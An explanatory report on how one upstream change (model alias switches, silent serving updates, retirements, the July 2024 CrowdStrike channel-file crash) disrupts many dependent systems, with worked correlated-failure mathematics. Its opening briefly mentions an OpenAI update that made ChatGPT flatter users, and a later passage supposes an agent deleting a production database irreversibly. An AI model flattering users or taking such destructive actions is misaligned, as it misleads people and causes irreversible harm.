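# Single upstream changes that break every dependent system at once

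## What an upstream change is and how it reaches dependent systems

An upstream change is an update, fault, outage or withdrawal at a supplier that other systems depend on. A dependent system is any product, agent or organisation that relies on that supplier to function. When many dependent systems share one supplier, a single change there can disrupt them on the same day, even if their owners have nothing else in common. In the best-known case, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Similar cases have since occurred in AI, because companies now build products on models that run on a provider's machines, where the provider can alter or remove them for everyone. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in June 2026 a US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Claude Fable 5.

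The damage seldom reaches every dependent system. Customers using an older version or another product from the same company are often unaffected, and much of what follows is about who was unaffected and why.

This report covers one change at one source, so it excludes two related subjects. The first is an attacker breaking into a supplier, which can also expose all of its customers, because stopping an attacker is a different problem from stopping an ordinary update that goes wrong. The second is mistakes that models from separate companies may share because their makers trained them on similar data, even though no supplier changed anything.

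### One request and the layers beneath it

An insurer might use an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out a task in several steps, to sort incoming claims. When a policyholder emails a photograph of a dented car door, the agent has to produce a short structured record of the type of damage, its severity and whether a human adjuster should look at it. To get it, the agent sends the email and photograph to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

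The request starts in the product layer, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), default settings, memory handling and tools that surround a model in a finished product. The insurer controls all of this if it built its own agent, but increasingly it may control only part. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company opened a public beta of its Agents API in September 2026. Customers use the API to build agents on software that OpenAI runs, which also handles compaction, the shortening of a long conversation so that the model can keep working on it. On 30 October OpenAI made compaction run in the background by default, and warned that this might increase the number of tokens (the units of text for which customers pay). OpenAI announced the change and left a setting to reverse it, but an insurer that had never touched the setting got new behaviour,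 and perhaps a larger bill, without editing its own code.

Some customers reach a model through another company's product. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a post on the user forum of the coding platform Replit, a customer asks whether Replit's connection to GPT-4o will stop working when OpenAI retires the model. The answer depends on the model name in Replit's own settings, which the customer cannot see.

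The request passes from the product layer to the API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another. The agent sends it to an endpoint, which here means an address plus a model name. The two are set separately. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, setting a different address "changes where requests are sent, not which model answers them". The insurer chooses the address and the model name, and the provider decides what they refer to.

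The endpoint relies on the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds, and on the serving software that runs them. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the serving side includes a request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. The router sends each request to machinery that can handle it, the classifiers screen for dangerous content, and the sampling logic picks each next piece of text from the probabilities that the model computes. A change to any of these components can alter the record that the insurer gets back, even if the weights are unchanged.

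All of this runs in a data centre, which the provider may own or rent, and the traffic travels over networks that belong to still other companies. Customers can reach Claude models through Anthropic's own API or through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so two insurers using the same model may depend on different operators.

| Layer | Who controls it | A change that needs no consent from the insurer |
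|---|---|---|
| Product layer | The insurer, or the company that supplies its agent software | A new default setting |
| API and endpoint | The provider, though the insurer chooses the model name | The provider points the name at a newer model |
| Serving software | The provider, or a cloud company offering the model | A stricter safety classifier |
| Model weights | The provider | A new version, or retirement of the old one |
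| Data centre | The provider or a cloud company | Maintenance that goes wrong |
| Network | Telecoms and internet infrastructure companies | A faulty routing change |

Contracts require little consent from the customer. Under the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement, which a newer version replaced in January 2026, the company could update its services periodically. It had to notify the customer only if an update "materially reduces" functionality. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to end the contract, on thirty days' notice. This remedy does not help an insurer if the service works as well as before in general but has become worse at the insurer's one task.

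The provider is a dependent system too. ConductAtlas' *Unilateral Suspension Right*, a record from a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes Anthropic's commercial terms as of May 2026. Under those terms, Anthropic could suspend a customer's access if a vendor cut off something Anthropic needed to provide the service, and it accepted no liability for the customer's losses.

### Aliases and snapshots

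A model name is either a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is a dated version of the model that the provider promises not to change. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to a newer version at any time, so a customer that uses one agrees in advance to accept those newer versions.

Google says in its list of Gemini models that its stable models "usually don't change", and it advises most finished applications to use one. A "latest" name such as gemini-flash-latest switches to each new release, after two weeks' notice by email. On 19 May 2026, Google put its new Gemini 3.5 Flash behind that alias, according to a copy of Google's release notes at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Any program that requested gemini-flash-latest got a different model from then on, while programs that requested a specific older model kept getting it. Anthropic's documentation from 2025 described similar "latest"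 aliases, which the company typically moved within a week of a new release.

A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version of that model. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 looks almost identical but refers to a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped dates from its model names with that generation. The company has had to correct customers who assume it is an alias. OpenAI's gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

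A snapshot does not freeze everything either. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind a model name, but it reserves the right to change the serving software and says that such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. OpenAI's Ted Sanders gave a similar assurance about weights in a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that a changed model would get a new name in the API, since silent changes would be "very annoying to API customers", and named one exception, the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. These are the companies' own promises, and outsiders cannot directly inspect the weights behind an endpoint to check them.

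The promises also cover only the API. In ChatGPT, the product that most people use, one name can refer to several models in succession, or to two at the same time. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for paying users of ChatGPT's chat mode and kept the name (OpenAI, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, 2026). It did not change the version behind Codex, its coding agent, and ChatGPT's Work mode. Because the two versions share a name, OpenAI's safety report on the release, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes them by month, as "July" and "August".

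Versions of a model that share a name can differ enough to matter. The same report includes test scores for GPT-5.5 Instant, the earlier everyday model. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policy rose from 83.9% at launch to 85.2% after an update in May 2026 and 96.7% after another in June. On prompts about hate, the share was 100% at launch and in May, then fell to 96.5% in June. OpenAI built these tests from difficult cases and warns that scores vary somewhat between runs, so the small drop may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise on self-harm. According to its release notes, OpenAI made the May update in the API as well as in ChatGPT.

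OpenAI announced that update. A silent update is a change to a deployed model or its settings that the provider does not announce. Developers normally download a numbered version of a software library, test it and keep it until they have a reason to switch. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *Test Before You Deploy* that developers cannot do this with hosted models, because providers change weights, safety policies and serving software behind an unchanged endpoint. That claim is too broad for weights if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their promises about snapshots, but it is true of aliases and, according to Anthropic, of the software around the model.

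### Outages, altered answers and withdrawals

What the insurer notices depends more on what its agent receives than on the layer where the change happened. The service may stop or return different responses, or the provider may withdraw it.

During an outage, the agent gets an error or no response. Since September 2026, OpenAI's API has returned code 503 when a model is overloaded and code 429 when a customer's own traffic rises too fast, sometimes with a time to wait before retrying. A program can recognise these codes on the first failed request. Claims pile up and someone at the insurer hears about it within minutes, unless the outage is short and the agent is instructed to retry without alerting anyone.

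Altered answers produce no such signal. On 22 September 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later it announced that it had fixed a bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. The bug was in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers a model can process. An insurer using either model would have received a complete, correctly formatted record for the dented door both before and after the fix. The judgement in the record might have been worse before the fix, but someone would have had to compare it with the photograph to notice. The fix was also an upstream change, made without changing the models' names. If the insurer had adjusted its instructions to compensate for poor image reading, those adjustments might now do harm. OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

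Randomness makes altered answers even harder to spot. A model can respond differently to the same request twice in a row, so one odd answer proves little. Chishti and colleagues ran into this problem in a small trial of seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote database code that passed every test one day, but the next day its code failed a test for safe encoding. They read this as a hint of an unannounced change in the infrastructure. The evidence is weak because they used Claude's web interface, which shows no fixed version number, and some of their prompts passed in one run and failed in another for no visible reason. They concede that a customer cannot tell whether a shift came from new weights, a new safety policy, the serving system or chance.

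When a provider withdraws a model, requests fail as they would in an outage, but waiting does not help. On Google's cloud, a request that names a retired model typically returns a 404 ("not found") error. Providers can withdraw even fixed snapshots, and OpenAI is due to shut down four dated versions of GPT-5 on 10 December 2026. Customers usually get months of warning, but the notice can be unclear. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer running one of the four in a live product asks whether the undated alias will survive and says they can't tell from the notice. A provider can also retire an interface but keep the models, as OpenAI did with its Assistants API in August 2026. Programs written for the old interface then stop working.

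A legal order can lead a provider to suspend access without warning. The May 2025 agreement let OpenAI suspend access where the law required it, and do so without prior notice where reasonably necessary.

### Why suppliers update everyone at once

Despite these risks, a central update is often better than letting each customer decide when to change. The most obvious reason is speed. When OpenAI fixed the image bug, every customer of the two models got the repair without doing anything. When customers install software themselves, each has to act, and some put it off for months. That delay is worst for security faults, because attackers can keep exploiting them wherever the old version still runs.

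Cost also gives providers a reason to retire old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says it retires them because the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available rise roughly in line with their number. It repeated the point in 2026 when it made an exception for one older model, Claude Opus 3. OpenAI updated the model behind its chat-latest alias on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, or about every 51 days. At that pace, keeping each version available for a year would mean running about seven at once, at roughly seven times the cost of one if OpenAI's costs rise the same way as Anthropic's.

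Fewer versions are also easier to maintain and to choose between. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company began retiring a group of little-used older models in September 2025 to improve reliability and make the choice simpler for developers. Most users also want the improvement that a new version brings. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI, and few of them would have looked for a setting to switch on the improvement.

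The customers who lose out are those who need a model's behaviour to stay the same. OpenAI recommends its named GPT-6.2 models for finished products and offers chat-latest for trying out improvements, which serves a company like the insurer well enough. But for some models OpenAI has offered only the moving name. In *Feature Request*, another post on its developer forum, a user asks for a dated version of gpt-5-chat-latest so that published research results stay reproducible. A second user replies that this model did the job after long trial and error, but the standard GPT-5 could not match it and there was no way to pin it.

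## Why one shared failure differs from many separate ones

Suppose 1,000 insurers each use an AI agent to sort claims, and each agent has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, ten agents fail per day, whether each has its own supplier or all rely on one. Sharing a supplier changes how far the number of failures on a single day can stray from that average.

Each of N dependent systems has a chance p of failing. If a failed system counts as 1 and a working one as 0, each count has a mean of p and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of p(1−p). Means always add, so the expected number of failures is Np however the failures are linked. The variance of the number of failures is the sum of the individual variances, Np(1−p), only when the failures are independent. Otherwise it also includes a covariance term for each pair of systems, which measures how much the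 two tend to fail together.

If every system fails for separate reasons, the covariances are zero and the variance of the total is Np(1−p). If a single cause takes down all of them or none, the total is either N or 0, and its variance is N²p(1−p). For the 1,000 insurers, the variance is 9.9 in the separate case and 9,900 in the shared one. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures the typical distance from the mean. It is about 3 in the separate case and about 100 in the shared one.

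An average of ten of the 1,000 agents fail per day, whether the causes are separate or shared. With separate causes, between four and sixteen agents fail on more than 19 days in 20, and more than twenty fail on fewer than one day in 500. With one shared cause, no agents fail on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day.

Most real groups of customers fall somewhere between these extremes. If every pair of systems has the same correlation ρ, the variance is Np(1−p) × (1 + (N−1)ρ). A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 3.1 to 10.4, and 0.1 raises it to 31.6. Such weak correlations matter because 1,000 systems form 499,500 pairs.

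Adding more agents doesn't make the effect of a shared failure more predictable either. With separate causes, the standard deviation falls from 31% of the mean for 1,000 agents to 3% for 100,000, so anyone responsible for a large group can plan around the average. With one shared cause, it stays at about ten times the mean regardless of group size.

### Redundancy and the beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers faced this problem decades ago. A reactor's safety systems contain duplicate pumps and sensor channels so that one can fail without harm. If each of two channels fails with probability 0.01 and the failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.0001. That figure is far too low if a single maintenance error or design fault can disable both channels. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

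The beta-factor model, which corrects for this, comes from Fleming (1974), in *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems*. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 handbook that Fleming co-wrote, describes it as the first model that analysts applied to common causes in practical risk studies. It divides each channel's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable every channel at once, and the rest comes from causes particular to that channel. Two channels then fail together in one of two ways: the common cause strikes, with probability βp, or each channel happens to fail for its own reasons, with probability ((1−β)p)². The total is approximately

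βp + ((1−β)p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is 0.000081. The sum is about 0.0011, or about eleven times the figure for independent failures.

Almost all of that comes from the common cause, so adding a third channel helps very little. It cuts the risk from 0.00108 to 0.00100, whereas it would cut the risk a hundredfold if failures were independent. Adding more channels can't bring the risk below 0.001, but halving β with only two channels brings it down to 0.0006. Similarly, if an insurer backs up its claims agent with a second agent on the same provider's model, the backup helps only with the insurer's own faults. Using a different provider for the backup can lower β, as long as the two providers don't share an underlying dependency.

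Engineers estimate β from failure records. For systems with two channels, the usual estimate is 2n₂/(n₁ + 2n₂), where n₁ is the number of times one channel failed alone and n₂ the number of times both failed. A record of 90 single failures and 5 double failures gives β = 0.1. This formula applies to plants that test both channels together. If plants test the channels in turn, the same record gives roughly half the value, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook, and analysts often don't know which method a plant used.

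β also depends on how people operate the equipment. The handbook gives the example of three pumps that technicians service a month apart, testing each one a month after its service. A mistake made on the first pump will probably come to light before anyone repeats it on the third, so the analyst can drop that mistake from the list of common causes. Staged release applies the same idea to software.

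Plant records show that common causes often spare some components, but the beta-factor model assumes that every common cause disables the whole group. According to the handbook, the model is only slightly pessimistic for up to three or four channels and too pessimistic beyond that. An AI provider with thousands of customers is far outside this range.

The handbook also covers models that allow for partial damage. In one, the binomial failure rate model, some shocks destroy every component, while others give each component a fixed chance of failing. Suppose that a faulty update arrives on one day in 30 and breaks each of the 1,000 agents with a probability of 30%. The average is still ten failures a day, but about 300 agents fail on a day with a faulty update. The standard deviation is 54, which is about half the figure for a total failure but still 17 times the figure for separate causes.

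### Damage that grows faster than the number hit

So far each failure has counted the same, whether it happened alone or with 999 others. But a failure often does more harm when others happen at the same time, because everyone affected wants the same help.

Suppose a technician needs an hour to repair a failed agent, and ten technicians serve all 1,000 insurers. If ten agents fail, each is running again within an hour, and the total downtime is 10 agent-hours. If all 1,000 fail at once, the repairs take 100 hours. The average agent is then down for 50.5 hours, and the total downtime is 50,500 agent-hours, which is 5,050 times as much as before from only 100 times as many failures.

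The expected number of failures per day is ten in both cases, but the expected downtime is about 45 times greater when the cause is shared. With separate causes, downtime averages about 11 agent-hours a day, slightly more than ten because on some days more agents fail than there are technicians. With one shared cause, it averages 1% of 50,500, or 505 agent-hours.

Substitutes run short in the same way. If a rival provider has room for 100 more insurers, any one insurer can reasonably plan to switch to it, but if all 1,000 try on the same morning, 900 will be unable to.

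Human reviewers can be in short supply too. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in a personal capacity, represent this with an index in their monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. The index takes the harm an agent could do and subtracts the harm its human and technical controls could prevent or reverse, with both weighted for current conditions. In their example, the potential harm is 1 and the capacity of the controls is 1.5. In calm conditions the weights are 0.3 and 1.0, so the index is −1.2 and the controls have more capacity than they need. Under stress, more of the potential harm becomes active while reviewers fall behind. The weights become 2.2 and 0.4, and the index rises to +1.6 even though the controls are the same. They apply the idea to hospitals whose triage assistants share one model. When a new pattern of illness throws that model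 off, the assistants handle more of the severe cases just as clinicians run out of time to overrule them.

### When a shared supplier is still the better choice

None of this shows that customers should avoid sharing a supplier. The 45-fold difference above rests on two assumptions, and both can be wrong.

A shared supplier that specializes in the work may well fail less often than separate ones would. If 1,000 insurers each ran their own model, many would run it badly. A specialist can keep engineers on duty at all hours and pay for tests that no single insurer could afford. It can also fix a fault that one customer reports before the fault affects the others.

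Technicians have to repair the agents one by one when a fault leaves damage on each customer's machines. When the fault is at the provider, a single repair restores service for everyone, as it did with OpenAI's image bug.

As the table shows, a very bad day for the 1,000 insurers means 20 failures if they use separate suppliers and 1,000 if they share one.

| Arrangement | Mean failures per day | Standard deviation | Mean downtime (agent-hours) | Downtime from a very bad day |
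|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suppliers, 1% chance of failure each, repaired one by one | 10 | 3.1 | 11 | 30 |
| One supplier, 1% chance, repaired one by one | 10 | 99.5 | 505 | 50,500 |
| One supplier, 0.2% chance, repaired one by one | 2 | 44.7 | 101 | 50,500 |
| One supplier, 0.2% chance, one central repair within an hour | 2 | 44.7 | 2 | 1,000 |

In the last row, sharing a supplier reduces average downtime by more than 80% but makes a very bad day over thirty times worse. This trade-off is typical. If losses are proportional to the number of failures, sharing a supplier lowers the expected loss whenever that supplier is more reliable than the separate ones. It worsens the worst case whenever the shared supplier is more likely to fail than all the separate ones are to fail on the same day. With 1,000 independent systems, the chance of them all failing together is practically zero, so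 even an excellent shared supplier makes the worst case worse. If customers have to queue for repairs, the shared supplier must be about 45 times as reliable as the separate ones to match them on average.

People can reasonably disagree about the last row, because the average and the worst case affect different people. An individual insurer is down on 0.2% of days instead of 1%, and it has little reason to care that its competitors are down on the same days. A policyholder who urgently needs a payout may care. A regulator will, and so will any company that has insured all 1,000 insurers against outages, since it would have to pay every claim at once.

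### Shared failure in research on AI

Writers on AI risk have taken up the idea, though few have worked it out in detail. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list "homogeneity and correlated failures" among the dangers of connecting many AI agents in networks. They say AI is especially prone to such failures because software is easy to copy, which lets a developer spread the huge cost of training one model over millions of running instances. Their subject is agents that interact, but a bad upstream change could make the 1,000 insurers' agents all fail together even if they never exchanged a message.

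The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The report has no separate section on single points of failure, but the dilemma is hard to resolve for shared failures because a supplier can look perfectly reliable until it fails and disrupts every system that depends on it.

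Nagaraj and Lee give the fullest mathematical treatment. They consider a "fleet" of agents built on the same model. The harm from each agent is the sum of the harm from a shock that hits the whole fleet and the harm from the agent's own mistakes. The shock occurs with probability q and, when it does, adds an average of M to each agent's harm. The agents' own mistakes are independent of each other and of the shock, with an average harm of μ.

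They then measure expected shortfall, a standard statistic in finance, which here means the average harm per agent across the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%. As the fleet grows, the agents' own mistakes average out to μ, but the shock doesn't shrink. If t is the share of episodes that count as worst, and the shock is no more common than that, expected shortfall settles at

Mq/t + μ

while the ordinary average is only Mq + μ. Adding agents cannot close the gap. In their worked example M is 1, q is 0.03, t is 0.05 and μ is 0.15. The shock is present in three-fifths of the worst episodes, so expected shortfall is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75, against an ordinary average of 0.18. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752.

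From this and related results, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that reducing the worst-case harm requires limiting shared dependence on any single model. The theorem supports this for the worst case, but it doesn't establish how well the alternatives would perform. Suppose the agents instead used separate models with no common shock and an average harm of m. In a large fleet, expected shortfall would then also be close to m. With the numbers above, separate models are better on both measures if m is below 0.18, and the shared model is better on both if m is above 0.75. Between those values, the shared model does less harm on average but more in the worst episodes. That range is wide, and where a real group of customers falls depends on the quality of the available models, which can't be determined from a theorem about shared shocks.

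They also find that a quick central fix doesn't help with every failure. Some actions, such as deleting a production database, can't be undone, so neither later review nor rollback reduces the harm. Denying agents the ability to take the action does reduce it, as does exposing fewer of them to the shock. In their example of irreversible harm, expected shortfall is 0.304 when the shock reaches the whole fleet. The same formula gives 0.157 when the shock reaches half.

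Using different models may not remove every common cause of failure. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents with nothing in common can still fail together if they copy each other more under stress. It is still a conjecture that AI agents do this. Nagaraj and Lee cite experiments by Hansen and Lee (2025) in which AI agents followed the crowd less than human professionals did, but they note that nobody has tested whether this changes under stress.

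Nagaraj and Lee say that all their parameters are "illustrative", chosen to show how the mathematics behaves, and that how to estimate real values is largely unsolved. The probability of the common shock, q, is the hardest to estimate because a fleet's whole history may contain one such event or none. Nuclear engineers could at least pool records from many plants.

Uncertainty about q, the probability of a shock, matters far more for the worst case than for the average. In the example, raising q from 0.01 to 0.05 increases average harm only from 0.16 to 0.20, but increases expected shortfall from 0.35 to 1.15. A short record can't reliably distinguish these two cases, because even if q is 0.05, there is a 36% chance of seeing no shock in twenty episodes.

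## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file of detection settings for Falcon, its security product. Windows computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, but its customers needed days to repair their machines.

The incident is named after the file, Channel File 291. Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Microsoft examined crash records separately and, in *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024), confirmed the immediate fault, an invalid memory read in CrowdStrike's driver. It also found the file on the crashed machines but did not trace how the file's contents led to the bad read. For that step, outsiders have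 to rely on CrowdStrike and the two firms it hired to review its code. In TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, praised CrowdStrike's crisis response but doubted that the company was being "100% transparent".

### A sensor inside the kernel

Falcon's sensor is a program on each protected computer that watches for attacks and can block them. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware, the memory and every other program. Ordinary applications run outside the kernel, in user mode. If an application fails, Windows closes it and keeps running, but the same failure in kernel code stops the whole machine.

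Security companies accept that risk because a kernel driver, which is software that Windows loads into the kernel, can monitor files and processes across the whole machine and stop a malicious process before it runs. It can also load early in startup, before malware that hides there, and is harder for an attacker with administrator rights to disable. Microsoft's own security software uses a kernel driver too.

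CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. New versions of the sensor contain code, and CrowdStrike tests them at length, runs them on its own machines, and then releases them to early adopters before everyone else. Between versions, it uses numbered channel files to send out Rapid Response Content, which describes patterns of behaviour for the sensor to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024), channel files contain no executable code, even though their names end in .sys like a driver's. But the kernel part of Falcon reads them, so a channel file can still crash the machine if the code that reads it has a flaw.

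### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

Each channel file depends on a template type, a part of the sensor's code that defines the fields a detection rule can check. A rule written using those fields is called a template instance. When something relevant happens on the computer, the sensor collects a value for each field, and a component called the Content Interpreter compares those values with the rule.

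On 28 February 2024, CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor, which added a template type for attacks that abuse named pipes (channels through which Windows programs exchange data). The template type's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor code supplied only 20 values.

The mismatch did no harm for almost five months because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never had to read the missing value. CrowdStrike released the first such rule on 5 March and three more between 8 and 24 April, and all four worked. On 19 July it released another two, one of which had a specific pattern in field 21, so the interpreter had to read a value that did not exist.

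The sensor held its 20 values as a list of 20 memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. To get the 21st, the interpreter went one place past the end of the list and took whatever number was there, an error called an out-of-bounds read. In the crash record that CrowdStrike published, this number looked like an address but did not point to valid memory. The code checked for a zero address, but the number was not zero, so it passed. The driver tried to read text from that location, and Windows crashed. This happened when the computer next reported activity on a named pipe, not when the file arrived.

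According to CrowdStrike's full analysis, the new rule fitted the official definition exactly, so anyone who checked it against the definition would have found nothing wrong. The sensor code was one value short. The company's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the fault more simply, stating that the sensor expected 20 fields and the update provided 21, which makes the update sound malformed.

### Why the safeguards missed it

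CrowdStrike's Content Validator checks each new rule before release. It compared the one in the July update with a definition that listed 21 fields, and the rule passed. CrowdStrike calls this a logic error in the validator, which should have checked the rule against the number of values the sensor actually supplied.

Earlier tests could have exposed the mismatch, but all of them used wildcards in field 21. CrowdStrike's automated tests of the template type consisted of 12 fixed cases with hand-picked data, and they showed that the rules detected what they should. On 5 March CrowdStrike also ran a stress test with a rule designed to match every possible value. Such a rule can show whether the sensor slows a machine down, but it gives the interpreter no reason to read any particular field. No step in building the sensor compared the number of fields with the number of values.

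Microsoft's driver certification programme couldn't have caught the fault either. CrowdStrike submits each sensor version with the channel files current at the time, and the versions that crashed on 19 July had passed before the faulty file existed.

By July, CrowdStrike was releasing new rules of this type without first running each one through the interpreter. It relied instead on the March stress test, the validator and the record of four successful releases. None of these had ever involved a read of field 21, so all three could miss the same fault, like the reactor channels that share a common cause of failure.

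Two other safeguards would have worked regardless of what the tests missed. The first is a bounds check, a line or two of code that confirms a requested position is within the list before the program reads it. The interpreter had no such check for these inputs. With one, the sensor could have rejected the rule and the computer would have kept running.

The other is staged release, which CrowdStrike used for sensor versions but not for content. It would have left the fault in place, but the first machines to receive the file would have started crashing within minutes, and CrowdStrike could have stopped before the rest received it. The company justifies sending content quickly by saying that attackers change their methods quickly, and delaying a rule that blocks an attack in progress does leave customers exposed. That argument is weaker for this file. CrowdStrike says the file was meant to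 gather data on possible new techniques, so waiting a few hours would probably have done customers little harm.

### Which machines crashed

The file affected only Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and were online to receive it between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Windows machines that connected only after 05:27 received the corrected file. The faulty file went out in the early afternoon in Sydney but just after midnight in New York, so American office computers that were off for the night were safe, unlike servers that ran around the clock.

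CrowdStrike let customers keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind the latest sensor, so that others would run into any problems first. This did not protect them from the faulty file, because the setting applied only to the sensor's code. Channel files went to every compatible version at the same time. Only sensors older than version 7.11 were unaffected, because they lacked the template type. Version 7.11 had been out for almost five months, so a customer would have had to be far behind to benefit.

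In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Over 78 minutes, that averages about 109,000 devices a minute. Microsoft did not explain how it made the estimate. A count of crash reports alone would have been lower, because Microsoft collects only a sample of them from customers who agree to share them.

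More than 99% of Windows machines were unharmed, but the rest included many that other people depended on. CrowdStrike sells mainly to large organisations, and Microsoft attributes the scale of the disruption to the critical services those organisations run. Geller (2026) recounts that the crash halted work at airlines, banks, hospitals, stock exchanges, government agencies and emergency services.

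### Estimates of the cost

The most widely quoted figure comes from Parametrix (2024), a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. On 24 July it estimated that the outage would cost the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, $5.4 billion in direct losses. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the total covers lost revenue and extra expenses. It excludes Microsoft, smaller companies, foreign companies and public bodies, so it does not measure the worldwide cost.

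*CrowdStrike Outage Could Cost Fortune 500 Companies $5.4B* (Wodecki, 2024) reports, using Parametrix's figures, that the outage affected about a quarter of the Fortune 500. It hit three-quarters of the health care and banking companies on the list, 43% of the retailers, and every airline. Parametrix put the average loss at $44 million per company, which fits its $5.4 billion total only if the average covers just the 125 or so affected companies.

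| Sector (Fortune 500 only) | Estimated direct loss | Share of the $5.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Health care | $1.94 billion | 36% |
| Banking | $1.15 billion | 21% |
| Airlines | $0.86 billion | 16% |
| All others | about $1.45 billion | 27% |

Health care lost the most in total, but airlines lost far more per company, an average of $143 million compared with $6 million for manufacturers. Delta, one of the airlines, later sued CrowdStrike.

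Parametrix produced these figures five days after the crash, before most companies had worked out their own losses, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. The figures are best read as a rough guide to the size of the damage and which sectors suffered most.

Insurance covered little of the loss. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) puts the insured share at 10% to 20%, or $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion, because many large companies bear the first part of any loss and hold policies with low limits. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion, according to CIO Dive. The two ranges overlap, but this does not strongly confirm either estimate, because CyberCube's covers the whole cyber insurance market and Parametrix's covers only the Fortune 500.

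### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the machines

CrowdStrike released a corrected version of Channel File 291 within 78 minutes, but a computer had to be running and connected to the internet to download it. Every machine that had crashed still had the faulty version on its disk. Falcon's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that starts early, so on an affected computer it read the faulty file and crashed the machine again, often before the corrected file could download.

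Some machines managed to download the new file before they crashed again. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) first advised restarting the computer to give it a chance to do so, preferably over a network cable, because a wired connection comes up faster than Wi-Fi. If that failed, someone had to start the machine in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Many companies encrypt their disks with BitLocker, a Windows feature, so the person doing the repair might also need a separate recovery key for each computer.

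Administrators had no physical access to servers in the cloud. To repair one, they had to detach its virtual disk, attach the disk to a working server, delete the file and move the disk back. Alternatively, they could restore a copy of the disk from before 04:09, but they would lose anything saved after that copy was made.

The number of people available to make repairs mattered as much as the fix itself, as in the example of ten technicians serving 1,000 insurers. Microsoft had more than 5,000 support engineers working on the recovery around the clock (Microsoft, 2024). SecurityWeek reported that on Saturday 20 July Microsoft released a tool for making a USB stick that sped up repairs. CrowdStrike introduced automated recovery methods on 22 July. The next day it added the faulty file to Falcon's list of known threats, which allowed some machines with a strong network connection to recover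 without manual repair.

By the afternoon of 24 July, the number of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors online was more than 97% of what it had been the week before the update, and by 29 July it was about 99%. These percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they overstate how many of the crashed machines were working again. If a third of the sensors had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that about one crashed machine in eleven was still down. CrowdStrike didn't publish the share that crashed. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 29 July figure is consistent with either a complete recovery or one with some machines still down.

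### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, which it published on 6 August 2024, pairs each gap with a remedy.

| Gap | Remedy | Status on 6 August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison of fields and values when building the sensor | Build tools now check that the numbers match | In use since 27 July |
| No bounds check in the interpreter | A bounds check, and a 21st value in the sensor code | Update for version 7.11 and later due by 9 August |
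| Tests with only wildcards in field 21 | Tests with a specific pattern in every field | Complete |
| Validator compared rules with the definition alone | Validator also compares them with the values supplied | Due by 19 August; until then, only wildcards allowed in field 21 |
| New rules not run through the interpreter | Tests of every new rule before release | Complete |
| Content sent to everyone at once | Release to a small test group, then to successively wider groups | Complete |

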